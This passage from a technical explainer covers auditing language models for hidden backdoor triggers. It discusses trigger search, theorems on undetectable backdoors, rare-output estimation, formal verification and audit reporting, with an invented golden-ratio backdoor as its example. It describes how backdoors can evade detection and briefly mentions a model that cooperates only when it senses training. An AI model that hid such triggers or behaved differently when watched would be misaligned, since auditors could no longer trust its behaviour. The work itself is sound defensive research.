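| Warning sign in image attacks | Equivalent in trigger search |
|---|---|
| One large step works better than many small ones | The first round of swaps does better than a long run |
| An attack without gradients works better than one with them | Choosing replacement tokens at random does better than using the gradient |
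| An attack with no limit on the change still fails | A very long string or a soft prompt still can't produce a fixed payload |
| Random sampling finds inputs that the gradient search missed | Testing random strings finds a working one |
| Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate | Adding tokens doesn't lower the loss |

GCG's results with random replacements on one Qwen model suggest that language models can show something close to the second sign without any defence. An auditor who sees this should treat the run as a random search and judge it by the share of possible strings it tested, which is tiny for a five-token trigger.

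The five checks are much more useful for rejecting an empty result than for confirming one, because passing them all doesn't show that the gradients are informative. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) write in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, especially for defences that add random noise, although some uninformative gradients show none of the signs. Athalye and colleagues had themselves written that the list might not cover every case.

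### What theory proves about undetectable backdoors

Some backdoors would defeat any practical search, however well the auditor calibrated it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for classifiers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their proof covers auditors whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which includes every practical method. The exact result depends on the auditor's access to the model.

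If secure digital signatures exist, an untrusted trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that an auditor who can only run the original and backdoored versions cannot find an input on which they disagree. This rules out finding the backdoor by comparing their answers, but it may still be detectable from the weights.

For an auditor with the weights and the training data, the result covers only particular training methods for simple networks, including one for networks with a single hidden layer. It assumes that the trainer controls the random numbers used in training and that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Under those conditions, no practical test, including a gradient search, can tell the backdoored networks from clean ones, so the search must find nothing about as often on both. In the invented example, the probability of a backdoor would stay at 10 per cent after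 a search that found nothing.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked when detection is possible. They described the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function $f$, which answers yes or no, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker produces a function $f^*$ that gives a different answer from $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
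4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can read the function in full. With unlimited computing power, the best possible chance of being right is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions of this type can assign every possible combination of yes and no. The symbol $\Theta$ means that the formula is correct up to a constant factor. If $d$ is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in ten million, the chance of error is on the order of 0.01 per cent. If $d$ is a billion, the same backdoor could leave the defender guessing.

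The defender learns from the function's outputs on random inputs what its output on the suspicious input should be, then checks whether the actual output matches. Repeating this with new samples and taking a majority vote makes the result more reliable. The method fails when the functions are so flexible that their outputs on other inputs don't predict this one, or when the backdoor changes so many outputs that the samples include altered ones.

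A defender with limited computing power can detect hidden triggers in any type of function that a computer can learn efficiently. Some types also allow detection without learning. In a decision tree with uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to follow the input through the tree and check whether it ends at an unusually deep branch. But Christiano and colleagues proved that no practical defender can do appreciably better than guessing for the broad class of circuits that can carry out any reasonably short computation. The proof assumes that programs can be scrambled so that nobody can practically tell apart two scrambled programs that behave identically.

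### Why neither result settles an ordinary audit

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that undetectable backdoors can exist, but did not show that they are common or that a typical attacker would produce one. Most backdoors studied in this field come from poisoned training data, and Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that poisoning probably leaves detectable traces. Their result for auditors who have the weights does not directly apply to a large language model trained by standard methods.

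The positive results from Christiano and colleagues don't transfer any better to a trigger search, because the defender in their game already has the suspicious input. An auditor running a search is still trying to find that input, so a guarantee for the game would be more useful to someone monitoring a model in use. The game also requires the trigger to be chosen at random. Real attackers choose their own triggers, which in the game would let them make detection impossible.

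A concealed disposition that arises during training fits the game even less well. Christiano and colleagues discuss a model that learns to cooperate only when it sees signs that it is in training. Its trigger comes from the training data and the model's design, not from a random choice. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce deliberate scrambling, but that a trained network could still be hard to read in a looser sense. But a developer auditing its own model has the whole training history, which the defender in the game doesn't.

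The theorems mainly rule out the claim that passing some practical test proves a model clean, no matter who trained it. For an ordinary trained model, the miss rate still has to be measured.

### Estimating how rare the behaviour is

An auditor could estimate how often the behaviour would occur instead of reporting that a search found nothing. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate the probability that a particular token would be a model's most likely next token on a random input. They used models with one, two and four layers and outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for most of these outputs to appear by chance. They ran 4.3 billion random inputs to get the true probabilities.

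One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that makes the output more common, then corrects for having done so:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right]$$

Here $p$ is the original distribution, $M(x)$ is the model's output, and the last factor is 1 when that output is the token $t$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose only one input produces the token, and its probability under $p$ is one in a million. If $q$ raises that probability to one in ten, the method will sample the input often, but each occurrence counts for only 0.00001, so the average is still one in a million.

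To choose $q$, the method has to find inputs that produce the output, and one of Wu and Hilton's versions adapts GCG for this. If the search fails, the estimate is zero, which means only that the search found no such inputs.

Their other approach needs no working input. It records the model's activations on random inputs, splits each record into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the token. Wu and Hilton explain the appeal with a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a scrambled code. Finding an input that gives a particular code is practically impossible, but estimating that code's probability is easy because the codes behave like random numbers. The method's weakness is that it treats the two parts of each record as independent, which they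 may not be.

Importance sampling did best in Wu and Hilton's tests. However, they had adjusted every method's estimates, partly to remove estimates of zero, using the true probabilities, which an auditor doesn't have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the methods without this adjustment and found that the estimates from input search were often zero for the rarest outputs. Recombining activations avoided the zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities.

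Parulekar and Liu's new method also works on activations. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps, so that nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten, give one in a billion. The method matched or beat the older ones when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. Recombining activations did better when underestimates counted much more heavily, because it tended to overestimate, which is the safer error when claiming that a behaviour is absent.

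These methods are still far from ruling out a planted phrase. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a random pair of tokens matches a particular two-token trigger about once in a billion tries, which is at the edge of the range tested. For a three-token trigger, it is about once in 33 trillion. There can also be many triggers even when the probability is small. If one in a billion five-token strings produced the payload, about 34 trillion strings would work. The tests covered only tiny models, single-token outputs and inputs whose tokens were chosen independently.

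Other estimates cover full answers from larger models. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues underestimated the worst prompt's risk 34 per cent of the time. The researchers present forecasting as a complement to searching, since an optimiser can miss a behaviour if it searches the wrong kind of input or gets stuck. Forecasting avoids both problems but can't account for a planted password.

An auditor can also miss a behaviour by sampling too few answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token, but 74.0 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. Slightly rewording a request could change the probability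 of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

Sampling that many answers takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on the answers instead of the prompts. They altered the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In trigger search, an auditor who reads only one answer per candidate will almost always miss a trigger that works once in 100 attempts. This method could help to recheck the most promising rejected candidates.

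### Proving that no input works

The goal of formal verification is to prove that no input in a stated set produces the behaviour. The simplest method is to test every input in the set. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 150 prompts, an auditor can try every one-token trigger at one position in 4.8 million runs. If the model always picks its most likely next token and never produces the payload, this proves that no such trigger exists for those prompts and that position. The proof doesn't cover two-token triggers, other prompts or answers sampled at random.

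Larger sets require reasoning about many inputs at once. Suppose one part of a network computes $2a-b$, where $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 1. The result must lie between −1 and 2, so if the payload requires a value above 3, we know that no input in that range can produce it without testing any. But limits calculated this way are often wider than the true range. If $a$ and $b$ are always equal, for example, the result can only lie between 0 and 1. Over many layers, the excess can build up until the calculation can't rule out the payload even when no trigger exists, so a failed proof is not evidence of a backdoor.

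Carlini and colleagues note that when formal verification isn't possible, the failures a search finds give a lower bound on how badly a model can behave. A proof gives an upper bound, and a probability estimate gives neither unless its own error has a guaranteed limit. A proof is attractive because it misses no failures within the set of inputs it covers. But someone has to define the behaviour precisely and may define the wrong one, and the set may leave out the real trigger.

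Goldwasser and colleagues identify an obstacle to this route as well. If a training method always produces robust classifiers, and an undetectable backdoor exists for that method, then a practical verifier that never approves a vulnerable classifier must also reject nearly all the robust ones. Otherwise, it could tell the backdoored classifiers from the robust ones, and the backdoor would be detectable.

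One proposal is to check the training instead of the finished model. The trainer would prove that they followed an agreed procedure and used random numbers they did not control. Producing this proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The proof also helps only when the customer has specified the procedure, and many customers hire a developer because they don't know how to train a model. Even if the trainer follows a correct procedure, the model could still learn a backdoor from poisoned data.

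### What to report

A report that says only "We found no backdoor" omits nearly everything a reader needs to judge the result. The table shows what a fuller report might contain, using an invented audit of a chatbot for a golden-ratio backdoor.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | No string of one to five tokens makes this model write out the golden ratio on at least half of ordinary questions |
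| Model | The exact version of the weights, and the public model it came from |
| Target | The probability of the phrase "one point six one eight", with extra weight on the least likely token |
| Searched space | Start and end of the user's message; all tokens except the 2% that change when converted to text |
| Effort | 50 restarts at each length and position, 300 steps each, 256 candidates per step, 20 search prompts |
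| Final test | 100 new questions, ten sampled answers to each |
| Rejected candidates | Six strings that produced the phrase, all of which asked for it in some form |
| Optimiser checks | Gradient-guided swaps beat random ones; longer strings reached a lower loss |
| Calibration | Found 20 of 20 planted phrases of one to five tokens, so the miss rate could be up to 14%; 19 of 20 clean copies gave an empty result |
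| Not covered | Topics, writing styles, longer phrases, system prompts, triggers spread over several messages |

The auditor should list the rejected candidate strings in the report so that readers can rerun them on the original model or a sibling model, in case one was wrongly rejected. The auditor should also state whether they set the rules for rejection before or after seeing the strings.

An auditor who reports the probability that a model has a hidden trigger should also report the probability they started with, and how much of it they assigned to triggers the search doesn't cover. In this example, a reader who starts at 10 per cent and thinks the search covers every likely kind of trigger would end at no more than about 1.6 per cent. A reader who starts at the same figure but thinks half the likely triggers are topics or styles, which the search doesn't cover, would end at about 6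 per cent. These readers could disagree about whether to use the model even if both accept every measurement in the table.

Publishing the exact planted triggers would help an attacker avoid them, so the auditor can describe their types in public and give the strings only to a trusted reviewer. The auditor should also keep the weights, the settings and the calibration copies. When a better search method appears, someone can run it on the copies first, check whether the miss rate has fallen, and decide whether to search the original model again.
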